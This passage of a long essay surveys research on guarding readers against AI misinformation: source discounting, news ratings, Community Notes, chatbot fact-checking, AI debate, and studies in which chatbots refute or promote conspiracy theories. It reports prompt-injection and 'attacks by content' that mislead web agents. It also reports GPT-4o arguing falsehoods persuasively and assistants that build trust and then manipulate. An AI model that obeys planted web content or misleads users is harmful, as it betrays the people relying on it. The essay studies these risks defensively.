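| Passage praising AI | No significant change | No significant change |
| Plain disclaimer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Passage discrediting AI, before the article | Lower in both experiments | No significant change in either |
| Correction, after the article | No significant change | Lower |
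| Discrediting passage and correction | Lower | Lower, and not distinguishable from the control group |

The article's influence on people did not differ significantly between the human and AI bylines. The passage discrediting AI made people more suspicious of AI in general, but it did not clearly make them doubt what the AI had just told them. The correction weakened the belief without significantly changing trust in AI.

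Spearing and colleagues suggest that suspicious readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws. Readers may also have assumed that they would notice any misinformation. Either way, they seem to have treated their distrust as a reason to look for mistakes, and believed the article when they found none. A source filter is supposed to work without a search for mistakes. If the reader can't judge the economics, failing to find a mistake is only weak evidence that the article is right, and she should still give it less weight.

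In the second experiment, the discrediting passage reduced agreement with the article by 0.25 standard deviations, which just missed statistical significance, and the correction reduced it by 0.36. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that checking content works better than judging the source. The discrediting passage also seems to have helped, since people who read both agreed with the article less than people who read only one.

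A preprint, *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, reports more encouraging results for discrediting the source. Its 400 participants read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. A passage on how AI can mislead reduced both trust in AI and belief in the claims, and adding an educational activity reduced them further. Neither intervention fully removed the article's influence. With Spearing's second experiment, this suggests that general distrust of AI reduces belief in its particular claims, but only weakly.

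More specific information about a speaker may work better. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) attacked a source's credibility after people had read the misinformation. According to Spearing and colleagues, pointing out a conflict of interest or a poor record still reduced reliance on the false claims. Hey's participants also learned about a particular man's record. The passage in Spearing's experiments said that AI can mislead people, but gave no reason to think that this article would. A reader can tell herself that most of what an AI writes is fine, and that this article probably is too.

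The correction in Spearing's experiment also depended on trust, because participants accepted a short statement that somebody else had checked the economics and didn't check it themselves. Hey's results suggest they would have accepted the statement less readily from an unreliable blogger. Most readers refute a claim by finding a second source that deserves more trust than the first.

Neither these experiments nor those on disclosing a chatbot's instructions tracked distrust of an AI source for weeks. Psychologists' evidence on longer delays comes from studies of human speakers, many conducted from the 1960s to the 1980s.

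### When someone trusted repeats the argument

An argument can also lose its source when a person passes it on. If a man reads a chatbot's case against a vaccine and repeats it to his sister, she hears it as his opinion. She may know that he is honest and usually sensible, and has no reason to think about chatbots. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* mentions a similar risk, that someone who has seen a news story marked as disputed may later receive it from a friend without the mark.

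Even if the brother mentions the chatbot, his own reputation may matter more than its involvement. In Karabelnicoff and Madsen's email experiment, a colleague's reliability mattered about three times as much as a notice that ChatGPT had edited his advice. If people respond to a friend's message in the same way, they will mostly judge the friend rather than the AI.

How much the friend's word should count depends on whether he checked the argument. A friend who is careful half the time, and otherwise passes on whatever a chatbot gives him, is like the even mixture of speakers in the earlier example. His convincing arguments should raise the listener's belief only from 20% to about 25%, unless he says which ones he checked. She can ask where he got the argument and whether he looked anything up. His answer is evidence if he did, but otherwise she should give the argument no more weight than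 if it had come directly from the chatbot.

People who pass arguments on may also be more likely to end up believing them. In a 1982 study in the meta-analysis, participants read a message from a doubtful source. Some expected to pass it on to another person, and others expected only to receive more information. After two, five and nine weeks, agreement had changed by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.23 standard deviations among those who expected to pass it on, and by 0.03, −0.31 and 0.04 among the others. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero on its own, so this is only a hint. An effect would make sense, because people rehearse an argument's content when they prepare to explain it, and in a sleeper effect the influence of the content outlasts distrust of the source.

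### Discounting a message or avoiding it

The easiest way for a reader to keep her distrust from fading is to find out who is speaking before she reads. Hey's experiment supports this directly, and most research on the sleeper effect also suggests it. This is also a reason to put an AI notice at the top of an article rather than the end. But the effect of an early warning can also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025) supports repeating warnings, so a single reminder about chatbots in January may have little effect by a November election.

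She can also write down the source with the claim, for example "rent control reduces building, according to a chatbot, not checked". The best evidence that this helps is a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland. When people were reminded of an untrustworthy speaker just before giving their opinions again, their agreement had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. Without the reminder, it had risen by 0.11. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the evidence is weak. The timing of the reminder also suggests that a note is useful only if she rereads it before acting on the claim.

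Refuting the claim has better support, especially when combined with a reason to distrust the source. She should try to refute at least the claim her decision depends on. If she finds it is false, she should also look for the right answer, because people give up a false explanation more easily when they have another to replace it.

The remaining choice is not to read the argument at all. Kumkale and Albarracín found that people who received a message with a reason to discount it still agreed with it more than people who never saw it, both immediately and at the later test. Discounting therefore left some of the message's influence in place, which people can avoid by not reading the argument. Repetition is another reason for caution, since people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, one proposed explanation is that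 people forget where they first encountered the statement and credit it to a better source.

It is less clear how well a label protects people over time from the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it repeated. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) collected about 360 measurements of this effect. Only 40 involved statements marked as false when people first saw them, and about the same number involved a delay of more than a week.

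A reader who avoids an argument misses whatever was true in it. She loses little if she couldn't have told the true parts from the false ones and has somewhere better to ask. A patient who wonders whether to stop taking a drug can ask a pharmacist, and gains nothing by first reading a chatbot's best case for stopping. But if a reader is comparing two mortgages and can check each figure on the bank's website, she should read the chatbot's answer and discount the parts she can't confirm. A reader can also only avoid arguments she recognizes as a chatbot's, and one that her brother repeats at dinner doesn't look like a chatbot's.

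## Handing the filtering to someone else

Few people have time to look up every unfamiliar speaker, and many would not know how to judge the ones they looked up. A trusted filter reduces this work because one careful investigation can serve millions of readers. The filter might be a company that rates news sites, a crowd of volunteers, or an AI assistant. A reader can also have AI systems argue opposite sides while she decides.

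### Ratings of news sites

The American company NewsGuard employs journalists who rate news sites on criteria such as whether a site corrects its errors and says who owns it. Its browser extension shows the rating beside links in search results and social media feeds, so the journalists have in effect done a reader's lateral reading before she opens an article. In its own account of a trial of the extension, NewsGuard quotes the researchers as saying they tested such labels because they are easier to scale up than fact-checks and cover reliable outlets as well as bad ones.

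Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) ran that trial in the United States between May and July 2020 and reported it in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. They randomly encouraged some people to install the extension, surveyed 3,337 participants and recorded the browsing of 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no change in how much news people read from low-quality sites. The data also rule out even small effects of the labels on belief in popular false claims about the Black Lives Matter movement and Covid-19.

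Aslett and colleagues did find some evidence that the people who read the most misinformation moved towards better sources. These people have the most to gain from such an extension, but they may also be the least likely to install one without encouragement. Nieman Lab similarly reported that ratings offer a little hope if people use them.

The trial is now old, and it tested labels on links. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may never see the links. The trial's result still fits Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess's finding that a news site's reputation had little consistent effect on readers' policy views.

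An operator can get around ratings by buying a well-rated site and publishing false stories there until the next review. It can also invent its own rating body, as Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess did with Media Checkup. Or it can keep opening new sites, since a language model can fill one with articles in an afternoon, much faster than a journalist can rate it.

### What readers infer from a missing warning

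If a filter puts warnings on some false articles, readers may trust the articles without warnings more, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit* describes the original MIT research, in which "false" labels on some articles made people trust unlabelled ones more, including articles nobody had checked.

Some of this extra trust is reasonable. Suppose a share f of all articles is false, and the filter puts warnings on a share c of the false ones and on none of the true ones. The chance that an unlabelled article is false is then

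P(false | no warning) = f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

If half of all articles are false and a filter puts warnings on 80% of the false ones, only 17% of the articles without warnings are false, so a missing warning is evidence that an article is true. If the filter catches 30%, the figure is 41%. If AI systems then multiply the number of articles by ten and the checkers can't work any faster, the filter catches only 3% and the figure is 49%, compared with 50% with no filter. A reader who got used to trusting articles without warnings when the filter was good will now trust them far too much.

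The MIT researchers, including David Rand, also found that the effect disappeared when they marked some true articles as verified. Readers could then see that an unmarked article had not been checked. Filters that delete articles or rank them lower can't offer this remedy, because readers don't see what is missing.

### Corrections that opponents agree on

On the social network X, volunteers can write a short correction to a misleading post, and other volunteers rate whether it is helpful. The system, called Community Notes, doesn't simply count votes. It tries to find notes that are popular with people who usually disagree, and shows only those to everyone. Its published algorithm predicts each rating as

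rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates these numbers from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its popularity and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X displays the note only if that score passes a threshold.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 raters lean one way and 100 lean the other. One note appeals to 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, while another appeals to 75% of both. In a simple vote, the first note would win by 82% to 75%. An algorithm that gives both viewpoints equal weight would score the notes at about 50% and 75%, so it would rank the second higher.

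A faction can't push a note through by outnumbering its opponents, which is useful protection against a swarm of fake accounts. The drawback is that many notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes from before April 2025 and found that more than 90% of them had never been shown on X. Notes that were shown in early 2025 took about two weeks to appear, on average.

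Notes work once people can see them. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, compared with similar posts that had no visible note. Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had already happened. Early readers also learned about the problem only after seeing the post, and in most research on the sleeper effect, warnings are less effective in that order.

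Opposing sides can also agree on something false. An operator could run fake accounts that pose as political opponents, rate notes accordingly for months, and then agree on the note it cares about. Since 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, although people still rate them. A system that learned from past ratings what both sides find convincing could write notes that pass whether or not they are true.

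### Asking a chatbot to check a claim

A chatbot answers in seconds and will check claims that no journalist or volunteer has looked at. The company that made it decides which sources to prioritize, and the user usually sees a short verdict with a few links.

This help may not make people better at telling true from false. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans political headlines, some with a fact-check by ChatGPT, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2024. The chatbot correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines but rated most of the true ones "unsure". On average, its verdicts did not help people tell the two apart. People believed true headlines less when it wrongly labelled them false, and believed false ones more when it rated them "unsure". The model dates from 2023 and could not search the web. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a search-enabled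 model agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, so today's verdicts should be much better, although that doesn't change how people interpret "unsure".

Web search creates another problem, because anyone can publish pages for a chatbot to find. The Pravda network, a group of sites that republishes Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, puts out millions of articles a year that few people read. Many researchers suspect that search engines and chatbots are the intended audience. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of their answers.

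Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller problem when they tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. Only 5% of the answers repeated Russian disinformation, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the citations appeared in answers about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The questions may explain much of the difference, since NewsGuard sometimes worded its questions as if the false claim were true and sometimes asked the chatbot to help spread it. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Both results give reason for caution about a chatbot's answer on an obscure claim, because propaganda has the least competition from reliable sources there.

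### Why an AI that reads documents must judge their sources

AI agents, which search the web and carry out tasks for users, can act on what they read. Security researchers have mostly worried about hidden instructions on web pages, such as an order to ignore the user and send money to a stranger. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker doesn't need to give orders, because a lie can have the same effect. A website might offer a flight for £100 and promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter for hidden instructions will find none, but an agent told to buy the cheapest ticket will pay the £100 and may never get the refund.

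Schlichtkrull wrote 60 invented scenarios with help from Claude Opus 4, covering charity, finance, health, law, politics and useless products. In each, an agent had found a misleading document while researching something for a user and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. He tested 19 models. Without help, they included about 88% of the documents on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 62%. Nearly every model included the fake charities every time.

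He then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical report on its source, or both. Averaged across the models, the results were:

| What the model also received | Misleading documents it passed on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| Refutation of the content | 39% |
| Warning about the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation in all 19 models. This is some of the most direct evidence for source filtering, although it comes from models rather than people. Schlichtkrull's warnings were about the particular source, whereas Spearing and colleagues gave people a general warning about AI, which may be why Schlichtkrull's worked better.

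The test was easy in some ways. Schlichtkrull supplied correct warnings, while a real agent would have to find the evidence itself, perhaps among pages the attacker had also written. He notes that the best automated fact-checking systems get only 60 to 65% of real claims right. In addition, every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

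Larger models were not reliably better. The small Llama 3.1 8B let through fewer documents than the larger Llama models, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better than the more powerful Opus 4. These models are now more than a year old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable assistant will be more sceptical.

Schlichtkrull wants agents to work like human fact-checkers, who choose which claims to check, look for other evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision. Without that explanation, a user who gets only a summary can't tell that the agent believed a fake charity. He also expects more attacks aimed at machines, since people may feel less guilty about cheating a bot. When a new graphics card sold out in early 2025, for example, people posted fake eBay listings whose descriptions warned human buyers away, hoping resellers' bots would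 buy them.

### Hearing both sides

A reader who can't check an argument alone may still be able to judge it if someone competent attacks it. In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person still has to judge the content of their arguments to decide between them. A single adviser can leave out whatever hurts its case, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to bring it up.

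Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared the two arrangements. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, and gave them true or false claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Each judge gave an initial answer, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, and answered again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite sources. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the three rounds, across 448 sessions for each arrangement.

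| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Judges were right 10 points more often after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views and about 5 points among sceptics, though the sceptics' result could be due to chance. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change, for which debate's advantage was only about 4 points.

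Debate seems to have helped the mainstream judges mainly by stopping them from being misled. These judges switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions with either debate or a single adviser. But the single adviser talked them out of a right answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for debate.

The single adviser's results also give a rough likelihood ratio for being convinced by an AI. When the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, it convinced the judge 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. The ratio is about 1.5, enough to raise a belief from 20% to 27%. Because most judges had started with the right answer, more than half of those who switched (about 71 of 133) moved from right to wrong.

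Even after a debate, judges were wrong 30% of the time and often too confident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after listening to a single AI adviser. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges who heard only one adviser did worse than if they had said 50% every time.

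AI judges did better than people. A model asked to take on the background and beliefs of a particular kind of person was right 78.5% of the time after a debate. Such a judge would save the reader work, but she would again have to trust an AI's verdict.

The experiment's debates were also fair, which a reader can't assume of other debates. Both debaters ran on the same model, had sources and tried to win. An operator could instead give the side he favors a weak opponent, as a television producer might invite a poor speaker to defend a view he dislikes. The audience would then trust the winner more than if it had heard no opposition. A reader who uses debate should therefore choose the opponent herself, ideally a model from a different company.

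### Choosing the filter

All these arrangements require the reader to trust somebody. If she can't judge speakers, she may also struggle to judge the people who offer to do it for her, and if she asks another expert about them, she has to judge that expert too.

A reader's doubts about a filter's honesty limit how much its approval can raise her belief in a claim. Suppose an honest filter approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. If she is certain that the filter is honest, its approval raises her belief from 20% to 69%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has captured it and made it approve this claim regardless of truth, the ratio falls to 4.8 and her belief rises to 55%. If the chance is 50%, her belief rises only to 30%. A more accurate filter can't remove this limit, because it comes from her doubts about who controls the filter.

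*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, describes the same problem for the people who build AI filters. To know that an item is misinformation, they need to know that the process that selected it was reliable, but to know that, they need to know that the items it selected are misinformation. The paper calls this a "vicious justificatory circle".

Expert consensus is only a partial solution. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* mentions the philosopher Peter Vickers's list of 30 scientific facts that are very unlikely to be overturned, such as that the Sun is a star. Builders can test a filter on such facts, but people rarely argue about them in politics, and a filter that gets them right may still fail on harder questions. The paper gives the example of the phrase "killer vaccine". Some people have died after a Covid-19 vaccination, but that doesn't mean the vaccine killed them, and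 calling vaccines killers holds them to a standard of safety that people hardly ever apply elsewhere. A filter that looks for the typical features of misinformation could miss how the phrase misleads.

The problem is slightly less circular than the paper suggests, since time or a simple test settles many claims that were uncertain when someone made them. A filter's record on those claims is evidence of how reliable it is. But it is hard to extend a conclusion drawn from that record to moral questions, or to any others that are never settled.

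*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* proposes relying on many human intermediaries who pass on experts' knowledge and challenge one another, with AI as only one voice among them. This makes the whole system harder to capture, because an operator would have to corrupt many people instead of one program. But the reader still has to decide which intermediaries to believe, and an AI swarm can add fake ones.

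Choosing a filter is still easier than judging every speaker. A reader rarely has to choose one, so she can spend an evening on it, ask people she knows, and test the filter on subjects she understands. She can't do that for each of the hundred strangers she reads in a week. But a mistake in choosing the filter affects everything she reads.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that AI filters could protect people from manipulation, but only if people adopt trustworthy ones early enough. After what she calls a "point of no return", whoever controls the most persuasive systems could take over any attempt to certify an AI as truthful. Someone already persuaded to trust a manipulative assistant will also ask that assistant which filter to use.

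Barnes also explains that good filters may arrive late because a company has to pay experts to check whether a system explains things correctly, while it can train a persuasive one by asking people whether it convinced them. She imagines assistants that earn trust by being right about everyday matters that people can check, and then rely on that trust when they summarise news that people can't check. Nobody needs to plan this, because training on customers' approval already rewards an assistant for telling people what they want to hear.

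In the most optimistic scenario in *Risks from AI persuasion*, independent groups certify some AIs as truthful, and most people use browser extensions that block content from any source other than a certified AI or a certified human. On disputed questions, the certified AIs mostly report what each side believes. In the pessimistic scenario, people need filters to stay sane, and groups with different filters become almost completely isolated from each other. The paper also warns that even careful efforts to make AI truthful could lock in present biases, because people would train the filters on what they now believe.

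### Filters and moral change

Wei Dai, whose imagined argument software prompted Hoffman's essay, sees a similar danger in moral and philosophical discussion. He later described it to Paul Christiano in the comments on Christiano's story about a future in which AI goes wrong. Christiano expected people in such a future to be fairly safe from AI persuasion, because they would ignore strangers and automated systems would read most messages first and report what effect each was meant to have. Senders might also have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if the message proved harmful.

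Dai asked how this would stop an attacker who told an AI to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopted some religion or moral theory. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics. The only filter Dai could imagine would predict what the real sender might write and flag anything unusual, but it could also flag real senders who had reached unusual conclusions by thinking for themselves. In Dai's example, his own AI might warn him that if he told Christiano about a new idea, Christiano's AI would become more suspicious of him and might block him in future.

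Many people would then keep such ideas to themselves, and moral views would come to depend on what the filters predicted people would think. A filter trained on respectable opinion in 1700 would probably have flagged an argument for abolishing slavery. Dai added that people might be unable to correct the mistake, because anyone who proposed a better filter would look like an attacker trying to weaken the existing one.

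Christiano replied that a filter should examine what a message would do to the reader instead of guessing whether its sender is malicious. Recognising manipulation, he thought, takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker picks a message because it will push the reader towards some conclusion, an equally capable filter can see that too and allow for it. The principle behind this is that nobody can predictably shift the estimate of a rational observer who knows everything they know:

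expected estimate after the message = estimate before the message

Christiano's argument requires the filter to have as much information as the attacker and to recognise bad arguments. Dai doubted that a filter could recognise them in philosophy, where there is no agreed method for telling good reasoning from bad. Christiano accepted that a related difficulty arises when the right answer depends on information that other people have and the reader's AI lacks. The AI may detect that a message favours a conclusion but be unable to tell whether the sender chose it for that reason. He thought a pattern would become visible after several such messages. He also suggested postponing moral questions until the dangerous period was over, but worried that people would keep arguing online without protection. He considered the problem solvable in principle, but perhaps too hard for civilisation to cope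 with.

In a separate discussion, another alignment researcher gave Dai a simpler answer. The AI could warn the reader that an argument looks one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read it. Dai replied that an AI could say this about every philosophical argument, so the warning would carry no information. If she then read her own AI's counterarguments, she would be exposed to a second powerful persuader. The researcher put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI persuasion at about 0.1%, compared with about 10% for one caused by AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Dai thought that wrong goals were at most five times as likely as persuasion to cause such a catastrophe.

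Dai's objection is much weaker for factual questions, because if a filter wrongly blocks a claim about a drug, patients' outcomes will eventually reveal the mistake. In ethics, such evidence may never appear. Readers therefore have good reason to let an AI filter screen medical and financial claims from strangers, but to keep reading moral arguments, even strange ones, from people they know.

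## Checking that the filter blocks falsehood without blocking truth

A filter that rejects every message blocks every falsehood, but the people who use it learn nothing. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted only blocked falsehoods. A fair test also counts the true messages it blocks, including the sound arguments that a dismissal policy rejects.

### Measuring discernment

Researchers often test defences against misinformation by asking people to rate only false headlines. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, point out that such a test can't distinguish someone who is good at spotting falsehoods from someone who distrusts all news. They recommend showing people a mixture of true and false items and measuring *discernment*, the gap between how far someone accepts true claims and how far they accept false ones:

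discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

Suppose a man's average belief is 70 out of 100 for true headlines and 40 for false ones, so his discernment, the gap between the two, is 30 points. After a course on fake news, the averages drop to 55 and 25. Researchers who had shown him only false headlines would report a 15-point success, but he is no better at telling true from false. If the course had halved both averages, to 35 and 20, they would report a 20-point success, although his discernment would have fallen to 15.

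When Guay and colleagues reanalysed seven studies, they found that some interventions lowered people's ratings of true content as much as their ratings of false content. They think this can do more harm than good, because people come across far more true news than false. Rejecting a true report can also mean believing something false, as when someone dismisses good evidence for a vaccine and concludes that it doesn't work.

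A warning that makes AI less persuasive is not a success by itself. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the persuasiveness of chatbots because they persuade mainly with facts and arguments, the way people ought to persuade each other. But this is good only to the extent that the facts are correct and fairly selected. The experiments in which warnings about AI reduced persuasion by 48% can't show whether the warnings made people more discerning, because every chatbot argued for an assigned side of a contested political question. Orchinik and Rand recognise this and call for research on how to protect people from manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

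### When a uniform discount helps

Suppose each AI message moves a reader's belief by 10 points, towards the truth if the message is accurate and away from it if the message is misleading. If she reads 70 accurate messages and 30 misleading ones, she moves 700 points towards the truth and 300 away from it, a net gain of 400. A warning that cuts every shift by 48% reduces that gain to 208, so it does harm even though it weakens every misleading message. If only 30 messages are accurate and 70 are misleading, the same warning reduces a net loss of 400 points to 208, so it helps. A uniform discount has no net effect when half the messages are accurate.

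The table adds two filters that discount misleading messages more than accurate ones.

| Messages | No filter | All cut by 48% | Misleading cut by 60%, accurate by 30% | Misleading cut by 80%, accurate by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 accurate, 30 misleading | +400 | +208 | +370 | +500 |
| 50 accurate, 50 misleading | 0 | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| 30 accurate, 70 misleading | −400 | −208 | −70 | +100 |

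A filter improves on having no filter if

number misleading × discount on misleading > number accurate × discount on accurate

With 70 accurate messages and 30 misleading ones, a filter leaves the reader worse off overall unless it discounts misleading messages at least 2.3 times as much as accurate ones. The filter that discounts misleading messages by 60% and accurate ones by 30% improves discernment, because an accurate message moves the reader by 7 points and a misleading one by 4. But it still leaves her 30 points worse off, since she meets so many more accurate messages. This is why Guay and colleagues allow researchers to give true content extra weight when it is more common, provided they choose the weights before the experiment.

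Some errors may also do more harm than others. If moving towards a falsehood does three times as much harm as moving towards the truth does good, 30 misleading messages do as much harm as 90 accurate ones do good, so the uniform discount helps even when 70 of the 100 messages are accurate.

Few readers know what share of an AI's messages is accurate, and the share varies by subject. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who asked five popular chatbots health questions in February 2025. Two experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. If both kinds count as misleading, about half the answers are acceptable, which is almost exactly the break-even point. If only the highly problematic ones count, about 80% are acceptable and a uniform discount does harm.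 The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, so a reader would do better to vary her discount by subject. The audit probably makes today's ordinary answers look worse than they are, because the models are now old and the researchers deliberately chose questions that attract misinformation.

### What people lose by ignoring AI

The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with it about an unrelated topic.

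In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. In the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory no longer thought it more likely true than false, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers questioned these participants again after ten days and after two months and found that the effect had not faded significantly. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. Attitudes to policy faded much faster in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. This may be because someone who learns why a piece of evidence was wrong has less reason to return to the old belief than someone who has heard one side of a political argument.

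A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The AI did not significantly reduce belief among the few participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. This is what one would hope for, but these participants made up only 1.2% of the sample, so the estimate is extremely imprecise.

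Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those who trusted generative AI more changed their minds more. The researchers estimated a typical reduction of about 10 points among people with minimal trust in generative AI. Distrust therefore did not block the corrections completely, but it seems to have reduced how much people benefited from them.

In 2026, *Science* attached a warning to the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, because the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still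 show a reduction in conspiracy belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan offers more independent support. He told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

Later experiments extended the finding:

- *Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint, describes eight variations on the conversation with 1,297 people. The effect survived most of them.
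- Rand, in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced such beliefs among 1,224 Americans who held one. People who had disliked Jews at the start also became more favourable towards them.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers 789 people questioned within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the researchers repeated the experiment after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and AI could again counter the theories although little was yet known. They had told the chatbot to admit when there wasn't enough information to reach a conclusion.

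Some people in the 2024 experiments dismissed the chatbot as naive and rejected its accurate corrections. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, quote some of them, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." If people resisted because they thought the chatbot was gullible, then judging the speaker led them to reject the truth. But they may have called it gullible because they had already decided to resist, and the transcripts can't show which. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to ask people what they think of the chatbot before it starts arguing, which would help separate the two explanations.

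### The same method used to spread falsehoods

These results are not a reason to trust an arbitrary chatbot, because chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0–100 scale in the three experiments with GPT-4o.

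| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it | Share of claims clearly false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the effects of arguing for and against a theory did not differ significantly, so the truth had no advantage on average. It had a small advantage among people who changed their minds a great deal. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing against theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for them had little effect on the posts.

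Participants' impressions of the AI didn't help them tell when it was misleading them. They rated it about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, and thought its arguments were better when it argued for one. Their trust in generative AI also rose more after it had misled them. Stafford expects people to learn not to trust models that sacrifice accuracy for persuasion. That may happen when someone points out the errors, but these participants didn't notice them on their own.

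An instruction to be accurate cut the AI's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds and barely changed its power to refute them. Assuming all the theories are false, discounting every AI argument equally would do as much good as harm with the standard model if about half the conversations promoted the theories. With the instructed model, it would do more harm than good unless more than 70% of them did. Knowing that an operator has told its system to be truthful is therefore much more useful than knowing that the system is an AI, though the reader usually can't see the instructions. It also matters which model is speaking, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories in the fourth experiment.

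The damage was also reversible. After the standard and unguarded models had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory then fell below its starting level in both experiments. Participants received the disclosure and the rebuttal together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

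It is less clear whether lying itself makes an AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change for a strong test. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to get people to choose a particular answer. Persuaders who made technically true but misleading statements were more likely to succeed, as were those who used flattery, though these are only correlations.

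In the same experiment, persuaders made more false and misleading statements when they argued for wrong answers, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without an outright false one. A reader who checks facts and catches one false statement therefore has good reason to doubt the rest of the conversation. But judges often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so the true number could be higher than 51.

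### Judging the content without knowing the source

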